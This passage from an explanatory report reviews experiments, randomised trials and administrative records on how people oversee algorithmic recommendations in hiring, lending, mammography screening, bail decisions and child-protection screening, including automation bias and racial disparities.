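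A reviewer can therefore put bias back into a system after engineers have taken it out. The economist T. A. Khan has also raised the worry that accurate, unbiased advice could make a biased person discriminate more effectively. In the report's example, a woman would produce goods of quality 7 and a man would produce goods of quality 6. The manager prefers men and will hire the woman only if she seems at least two points better. Without the AI, he sometimes misjudges them as 8 and 5 and hires her. With an AI that gives him the true figures, he sees a gap of one point and hires the man.

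Gaudeul and colleagues tested for this and found that preferences had about as much influence with AI as without it. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants followed the AI's advice little more than half the time and so were hardly using its predictions to discriminate precisely. The danger could still appear where staff trust the system more.

Preferences can also determine which advice people accept. In what researchers call *selective adherence*, people follow an algorithm when it confirms a stereotype or an existing belief and question it when it doesn't. Suppose a fair system recommends refusing 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation to refuse a woman but overrides five of those to refuse men will refuse 20 women and 15 men. The disparity comes from the reviewer's overrides, though each may have had a plausible reason.

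The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own. The full report also cites a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which police officers trusted AI recommendations that agreed with their professional judgment. That could be reasonable in an experienced officer, but the officer won't catch errors that they would have made themselves. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were more inclined to follow advice that matched group stereotypes. They didn't find this among Dutch civil servants, whom they tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

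An earlier experiment suggested that people may use the same tool differently for different groups. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied pretrial release, where a court decides whether to free a defendant before trial. They paid online participants to predict defendants' risk accurately and showed some of them a risk-assessment algorithm's score. Seeing the score led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants also predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and were poor at judging its accuracy and their own.

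The participants were members of the public, not judges, so the effect may be larger or smaller in courts. The study's method matters more than the size of the effect, because an auditor who tested only the algorithm's scores would not have seen how people used them. Green and Chen concluded that anyone who uses such tools should evaluate how the tools affect real decisions.

### What the professionals said about their employers

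The Joint Research Centre team later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, who repeated part of the task while thinking aloud. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker asked whose perspective to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

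Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it could explain why telling people about a bias may change so little. A reviewer who thinks the bias serves the employer has no reason to act on noticing it. The full report cites Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. One explanation is that responsibility seems to shift to whoever told them to use it.

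Most interviewees didn't know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well.

They were more confident about what they could add themselves. They thought people were better at weighing an applicant's particular circumstances and at judging "soft" qualities in an interview. This is a good argument for human review when the reviewer knows something relevant that the system doesn't. But Gaudeul and colleagues point out that bias can also easily enter interviews, and an impression of someone's manner is much harder to audit than a grade for education.

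### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found people far more willing to follow a biased AI. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and got usable data from 528. In each trial, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

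Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the fifth candidate had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other. A single choice therefore shows nothing about bias, but if participants were unbiased, each group should get two of the three places about equally often across many participants.

Each participant did one round without AI and then three with simulated recommendations, in random order. One was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked résumés. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, the results were:

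| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people chose a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Results for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, were broadly similar, though some comparisons involving moderate bias were not statistically significant. People who had shown no clear racial preference on their own reproduced the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured.

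The ten-point gap under severe bias could equally reflect people pushing back against the AI or ordinary inconsistency. When the AI favours white candidates every time, any departure from its advice, for whatever reason, lowers the figure.

The result differs sharply from the 55% in the European study, but the two tasks were also very different. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, they had just stated their own preferences, and they earned more for choosing well. The American participants had four matched candidates and little besides race and the AI's advice to distinguish them, so someone with no racial preference could sensibly use the advice as a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow the AI's advice over a better candidate, only how easily its bias can affect decisions when candidates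 are close, as they often are near the cut-off for an interview.

### What reduced the effect

Some of the American participants took an implicit association test before they screened résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that some employers use in training on unconscious bias. This version measured how readily people linked racial groups with high or low status.

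Participants who screened résumés first tended to favour white candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Taking the test first shrank or reversed this difference. For high-status jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press report, described this as bias having "dropped 13%". The paper supports a weaker claim, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was. The test also seems to have changed how people matched race to jobs in general, and the analysis found no significant sign that it reduced the AI's influence. It might be a cheap addition to training, but an employer shouldn't count on it to offset the influence of a biased system.

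Noticing the bias may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. The Joint Research Centre's report cites a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI.

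People may be better at noticing familiar bias. Some American participants said the AI's recommendations hadn't been important to them. When the severely biased AI followed the usual stereotype, recommending white men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4% on average compared with having no AI. When it reversed the stereotype, their choices moved by 49%. This analysis was exploratory, and people rated the AI after making their choices, but it suggests that training built around well-known stereotypes could leave reviewers open to a system with an unusual bias.

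The European professionals who used the discriminatory AI rated it about as fair as the others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had explained what it did. This may be partly because each person saw only one AI and had nothing to compare it with. How much people said they had relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they had followed it. A company would therefore learn very little about how well its human oversight works by asking the reviewers.

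### A disparity that no single case reveals

Even an attentive, unbiased reviewer may be unable to see a disparity. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of fairness in the technical literature: *individual fairness*, where people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, and *group fairness*, where different groups receive similar outcomes in proportion to their size. A reviewer looking at a single file cannot check either one directly, because both require comparison with other files.

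Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to a bank for loans, and the two groups are equally creditworthy. The bank's system recommends approving 240 of the men (60%) and 200 of the women (50%). Ten loan officers divide the files evenly, so each reads 40 from men and 40 from women.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for one officer | 24 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 4 |
| Whole bank | 240 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 40 |

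The gap will vary by chance from officer to officer, and about one in five will find at least as many recommendations for women as for men in their own pile. An officer who sees a gap of four can't conclude much from it, because a system that treated both groups alike would give about one officer in five a gap at least that large in the men's favour. Across the whole bank, such a system would produce a gap of 40 or more in the men's favour only about once in 400 times.

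The officers would also struggle to correct the problem if someone told them about it. At the men's approval rate, 40 more women would have received loans, or four per officer. Each officer has refused about 20 women, and nothing identifies which four should have been approved. If the system mostly changes the outcome of borderline cases, each of those refusals will look defensible. An officer who overturned four at random would improve the totals but might still refuse the women with the strongest cases. Correcting the problem therefore requires systemic oversight by someone who has the aggregate figures and can change the model.

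Showing officers a refused woman's file beside that of a similar man who was approved would give them a chance to spot unequal treatment, but it may not be enough. The European professionals saw all applicants in pairs, and those given the discriminatory version of the AI also saw its grade for gender on the screen, yet their choices still shifted. The researchers could see the shift only because they pooled nearly 17,000 choices, 12 from each professional.

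Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes after human review as well as testing the AI beforehand. Without that monitoring, an agency that screens child-welfare reports, for example, couldn't tell whether its staff were narrowing or widening a racial disparity in the system's scores. The researchers also want organisations to review overrides for bias and to give decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The bank would need many months of an officer's decisions before it could fairly tell them that they favour men, because decisions on 80 files are subject to the same chance variation as the system's recommendations.

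## Randomised trials in workplaces, clinics and courts

A bank that compares its loan decisions before and after installing an AI system can't tell how much of the change comes from the system, because its applicants and the economy have changed too. Random assignment solves this problem. If chance decides which scans, defendants or children get the AI-assisted procedure, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the procedure. Trials in real work also involve the AI's ordinary error rate, the usual workload and real consequences, which most laboratory experiments lack.

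Researchers running these trials lack the known correct answers they would have in a laboratory, so they can seldom measure how often decisions are right. In a courtroom, for example, nobody knows whether a defendant who had to post bail would have committed a crime without it. Most of these trials also randomise whether the AI is used, while a person makes the decision in every group. They can therefore show whether a risk score helps judges, but not whether judges improve on the score. Testing that would require a group in which the score alone decides, which courts and hospitals are rarely willing or legally able to allow.

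### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The largest of these trials was in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

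The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that means 44% fewer readings, about one examination in eight went to two radiologists.

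| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found false positives in 1.5% of each group. The difference in detection was not yet statistically significant.

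The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers wanted to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, which they defined as a rate less than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported procedure passed because the upper end of that interval was below the 20% limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but a gap of roughly 82 interval cancers against 93 could easily be due to chance.

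The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. If these figures are taken at face value, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced after those two years or not at all. According to the position paper, finding them is a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since doctors want to find such cancers early, but longer follow-up is needed to show how many would ever have harmed the women.

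MASAI tested a division of labour between software and radiologists, but did not measure how well radiologists catch the software's mistakes. The most dangerous mistake is a low score for a woman with cancer, because it removes the second reader from a case that needs one. Such mistakes may not be rare. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 12.9%. A newer version raised the share to 93.5%, so a software update can change how many cancers get a second reader even if the hospital keeps the same rule.

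The Swedish results show that the gains outweighed whatever harm these cases did, but they can't show whether the gains came from the highlighted areas, from sending risky scans to two readers, or from giving radiologists fewer scans to read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design gives up the saving in work to keep the radiologists' judgment independent.

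### Recruiters with a better and a worse algorithm

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua could compare recruiters with the AI working alone because he knew the right answers. He paid 181 professional recruiters their usual hourly rates to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He had built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test. The recruiters had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and those who were accurate earned a bonus of up to $20.

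Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate the AI was. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards the results.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé | How often recruiters followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 | – |
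| 75% | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé than those with the 75% AI. This result gave the paper its title, and it fits the theory that people have less reason to inspect an AI that is usually right. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The group with the 75% AI was the unusual one, because it spent longer than everyone else. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, how many times recruiters clicked to open parts of a résumé, did not differ significantly.

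The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap between the groups with the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, favoured the group with the weaker AI more clearly (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural economics, doubts that this difference would replicate, and points out in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the instructions for the two groups barely differed. They told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". Collins is more optimistic about the finding on time.

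Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The results don't support this. Recruiters with high-quality AI were about two points more accurate than those with none, though the difference wasn't significant.

Recruiters also followed the weaker AI surprisingly rarely. They agreed with it in only 53% of cases, although it was right 75% of the time. Two judges who are right 72% and 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree in about 61% of cases, so the recruiters agreed with the AI less often than if they had ignored it. Perhaps they deliberately went against it, or perhaps the measure doesn't quite capture what it should.

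The clearest finding, which Collins emphasises, is that the recruiters' changes made practically no difference to the accuracy of the 75% AI and raised the error rate of the 85% AI from about 15% to about 26%. An employer who wanted only the most accurate shortlist would have done better without the recruiters. Even recruiters with the perfect AI rejected 15% of its recommendations, all of which were correct.

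More experienced recruiters were worse at using the perfect AI than less experienced ones, and benefited more from the weakest AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this to the experienced recruiters' habit of thinking for themselves. But the recruiters had no special knowledge to bring to these decisions. Like the algorithm, they were guessing a test score from a CV, and they could not interview anyone.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

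Judges have more information about a person than a recruiter reading a CV. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides at each arrested person's first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of the hearings to include the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

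In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. A *false negative* here is someone released on a signature bond who goes on to offend. A *false positive* is someone who has to post cash bail but wouldn't have offended without it. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because nobody observes what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

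Random assignment gets around part of this problem. The share of people who would offend on a signature bond should be the same in both groups of hearings, even though nobody knows what it is. It follows that

change in false positives = change in cash bail + change in false negatives

Suppose that judges who see the score require cash bail in an additional 2% of all cases, and false negatives fall by 0.5 percentage points. Then a quarter of the extra bail decisions involved people who would have offended, and the remaining 1.5 points were unnecessary. This method needs no assumption about how any individual would have behaved. For decisions based on the score alone, the researchers could calculate only a range, because they could not observe what would have happened when the score indicated release but the judge set bail.

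Seeing the score made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. With the score, the judge followed the recommendation slightly more often (in about 75% of cases instead of 70%), but required cash bail about as often as without it. The judge was also not noticeably better at choosing when to override the recommendation.

The score alone would have been harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the 25% in which the judge required it without seeing the score. Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white people, without a clear reduction in false negatives. The judge's freedom to disagree therefore seems to have protected people from unnecessary bail, although showing the judge the score achieved little.

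That conclusion depends partly on how bad each outcome is judged to be. The data clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent offence. When the concern is missed court dates instead, the threshold is 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below these thresholds, the data don't clearly favour either side.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which covers all the hearings. The score changed some decisions. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the score did not measurably improve the outcomes the county cared about. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and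 the researchers found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, also found no substantial effect on racial differences, but it found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in this county, and cash bail seems to have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For the other 95%, the judge's choice made no difference to either outcome. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the judge had little causal power over the harm, so better information could hardly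 have helped.

### The same score in Utah

A newer trial of the same tool had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Judges see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they choose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the score.

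When they did not see the score, these judges released about 18% of people without cash bail, although the tool would have recommended it for about 66%. When they saw the score, they released about 24% without cash bail, and they still required cash bail in roughly seven out of ten cases where they had seen a recommendation to release.

Whether the move towards release is an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail, the harm of a new crime and the regret a judge should feel about an unnecessary bail order. Imai and colleagues compare the two sets of decisions under different assumptions about all three. The more harmful they assume cash bail to be, the more the results favour showing judges the score. Under many combinations of assumptions, the data don't establish which set of decisions is better.

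Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores in general. A score predicts what someone will do if released, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that behaviour. Two people with the same 30% risk may need different decisions if bail would deter one and cause the other to lose a job. The researchers propose "triage scores" that take both possibilities into account, though they haven't built one for courts to use.

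The comparison shows that the same risk tool can be harsher than the judge in one place and more lenient in another, so a county can't assume that its judges will correct the tool in the same direction as another county's judges. It doesn't establish that live hearings make judges lenient or that paper files make them harsh, because the two places differ in many other ways and each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning scores into recommendations.

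### A score for child-protection teams

The best results for people working with an algorithm come from child protection. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they can investigate only about 30% of them.

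For a random half of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 predicting each child's chance of being in foster care within two years. The algorithm calculated it mainly from the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The team first heard the report read aloud, then looked at the score, then talked until everyone agreed. Using the score was voluntary, and teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

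Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, which neither the teams nor the algorithm's developers controlled. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them, and the index result is only just statistically significant, so the benefit is likely but its size is uncertain. The researchers found no detectable effect on later reports or foster-care placements, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on placements.

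The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Investigations shifted towards children who later turned out to be at greater risk of harm. Notes from the meetings suggest that the teams talked more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. The score may have saved them from piecing together the family's history, leaving more attention for the new allegation. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, including those where the workers had said they were unsure.

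The workers also had information that the algorithm couldn't take into account. A child from a family with no record gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long record gets a high score even if the latest allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of neglect.

The gaps in harm between disadvantaged groups (Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls) and other children were 50% to 80% smaller when teams had the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a command in their statistics software. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it,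 the two groups were investigated at about the same rate. The sample contained only 170 Black children, so the true effect could be much smaller.

No group in the trial let the algorithm decide alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams and led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. These estimates rest on modelling assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between teams with and without the score.

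A second trial found similar results for outcomes but a different pattern of decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that access widened racial disparities. Part of the fall in reports could be a direct result of the placements, since children in foster care no longer live in the homes that were reported. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help to show whether the children were safer.

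### Who was better alone, and who knew more

| Trial | Better alone | What the people knew that the system didn't | People's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammography | Not tested | Little; both examined the same images | Fixed by rule: one or two readers, depending on the score |
| Recruiters, 85% AI | The AI | Nothing obvious | Same as the AI's |
| Recruiters, 75% AI | About equal | Nothing obvious | Same as the AI's |
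| Dane County bail | The judge, if unnecessary bail counts heavily | What people said at the hearing | Decide, with the score as advice |
| Utah bail | Depends on values | The officer's account of the arrest | Decide, with the score as advice |
| Colorado child protection | Not tested directly | The new allegation | Discuss the allegation and the score, then agree |
| Northampton child protection | Not reported | Not reported | Choose cases for closer scrutiny |

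The Colorado teams had important information of their own and a set procedure for combining it with the score, while the recruiters had neither. This agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' laboratory finding that people add most where they are already better than the AI. But private information isn't enough by itself. The Dane County judge heard people speak at the hearing and still gained nothing measurable from the score, probably because the score was weak and the decision had little effect on what people did next.

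The Swedish radiologists had little information that the software lacked, yet screening improved. This may be because the rule gave the second reader's time to the riskiest scans instead of having everyone check everything. But the trial also used an easier standard of success, comparing radiologists working with AI to radiologists working without it. The recruiters didn't fail by that standard either, since both groups with imperfect AI were slightly more accurate than the group with none. Their contribution looks bad only when compared with the 85% that the better AI achieved alone, and nobody knows how the Swedish software would have done without radiologists.

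Differences between the trials can't show how much the procedure itself matters, because the tools, the people and the stakes also differ. In the Colorado trial, which took place in a single workplace, the score reduced disparities more when larger teams used it, possibly because colleagues questioned each other's first impressions. But the trial did not randomise team size, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. To test the procedure properly, the county would have to give every team the same score and randomly vary how many people discuss it, or whether they record their own view before seeing it.

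## Records of overrides in systems already in use

Trials are rare, and most cover only one or two workplaces, far fewer than ordinary records do. A court or child-protection hotline that uses a risk score usually stores the score and the final decision, so researchers can count overrides without changing how anyone works. The people making these decisions may also have used the system for years.

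The records often don't include the outcome. As in the bail trials, researchers can see whether released defendants offend, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. They can therefore sometimes see that a judge's lenient override was a mistake, but they have no way to see this for a harsh one.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it makes even the visible outcomes hard to interpret. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 200 defendants and the judge releases 50 of them, of whom 15 go on to offend. The judge presumably released the people who looked safest, so their 30% rate doesn't show how many of the 150 who stayed in jail would have offended. Child-protection agencies have a similar difficulty, since they learn much more about the families they investigate than about the others.

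### A fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, the staff who decide which reports to investigate have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would go into foster care. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen displayed a "mandatory" flag. Staff could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

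For more than a year, a fault made some of these scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros in place of information about a family, so the tool left out part of the family's history. The county later recalculated the scores, which let researchers compare the score staff saw with the one they should have seen. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff did not simply follow the score on the screen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated reports that should have scored higher led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15% of the other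 investigated reports.

Staff also overrode some scores that were too high. They did not investigate 34% of all reports with a mandatory flag, and 43% of those where the flag was a mistake.

A more cautious follow-up by the same researchers, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), points out that the fault did not affect reports at random. The reports with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways that even the corrected score missed, so staff may have been responding to the risk itself without noticing anything wrong with the score. Either way, they were using information beyond the score, which is the main thing one would want from an overseer.

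The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker because the follow-up found only 41 such reports, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. Staff also seemed more likely to investigate these reports than similar ones without a flag, and the investigations less often led to services. Neither result met the researchers' 1% threshold for statistical significance, but together they are tentative evidence of automation bias. People can give mistaken flags too much weight even if they override them more often than correct ones.

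So the Allegheny staff were best at catching risks that the tool had understated, whereas the radiologists in Taib's mammogram experiment missed many cancers when the AI marked nothing. The difference is probably due to the information available to them. Hotline staff had heard the allegation and could open the county's own records, where the family's history was still correct. A worker who read the file would see the missing history without having to suspect the tool. It would be harder to catch an error that a model made with correct data.

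Staff corrected individual cases, but their corrections did not quickly reveal the fault. The tool displayed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the problem if they had seen the inputs. They also warn that workers shown the inputs might trust the display and stop opening the original records. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, real-time oversight worked but systemic oversight lagged.

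Many of the workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. It isn't clear that people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which studied how hotline workers' experience relates to their decisions, advises agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve what experienced workers know.

### Racial disparities with and without the workers

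In the second Allegheny study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the tool alone decided, and every report with a score of 15 or more was investigated. Under that policy, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions, made with the tool's help, was 9 points.

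The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset. Their rerun, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), changed every figure but kept the main result:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
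| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, from a score of 15 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the new data, the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of the children, while the workers investigated about 47%, so some of the difference in the gap may come from the choice of cut-off. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the workers with a tool-only policy that investigates the same number of reports. On that basis, the workers' advantage is smaller but still substantial, with a gap of 9 points compared with 15 under the tool alone.

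The tool alone originally seemed more accurate than the workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%), but this finding also changed in the rerun, where the tool was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was later removed from home or reported again. But the decision itself affects both outcomes, because a family that the county never investigates is less likely to lose a child to foster care.

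Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 of the staff. Several said the tool scored families with long histories in public systems too high and gave too little weight to the new allegation. In one case it gave the top score of 20 to a report about a child already in custody. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would have achieved nothing. Black families are more likely to have records in these systems, so discounting such records would narrow the racial gap even if no worker considered race. Five caseworkers, however, said they allowed for racial bias among the people who report families.

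Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call this comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using data from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. The effects were concentrated among high-risk reports.

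Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, and Fogliato and colleagues found no effect on the gap over a shorter period. The objection is still fair, because Cheng and colleagues' comparison measures what staff add to the tool. That is useful to a county tempted to save money by removing the staff, but a county deciding whether to buy a tool needs the before-and-after comparison, which measures what changes when staff start using one.

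A smaller gap between Black and white children isn't necessarily an improvement, since one group may face more danger at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated errors as well as gaps, and found that unnecessary investigations and missed cases both became less common for both groups. But their error estimates depend on later removals from home, which are official decisions and not a direct record of harm.

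### Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail records give a much less favourable picture of overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated whether judges who departed from an algorithm's recommendations did better than the algorithm would have done. The records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. But defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar groups of people, and stricter judges detain some defendants whom lenient ones would release. The researchers used outcomes under the lenient judges to help estimate the ones missing for the stricter judges.

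About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to have overreacted less to striking events. The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive, because researchers can't observe what judges were thinking.

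An average would hide the minority of judges who override well. Encouraging every judge to override would produce mostly bad overrides, but abolishing overrides would also remove the good ones. A court might do better to identify the judges whose overrides help, though that takes many cases per judge and a method for handling missing outcomes. The finding also concerns misconduct before trial, and a comparison between judges and a score can depend heavily on what counts as harm. In the Dane County trial, the judge compared well with the score if unnecessary bail counted heavily.

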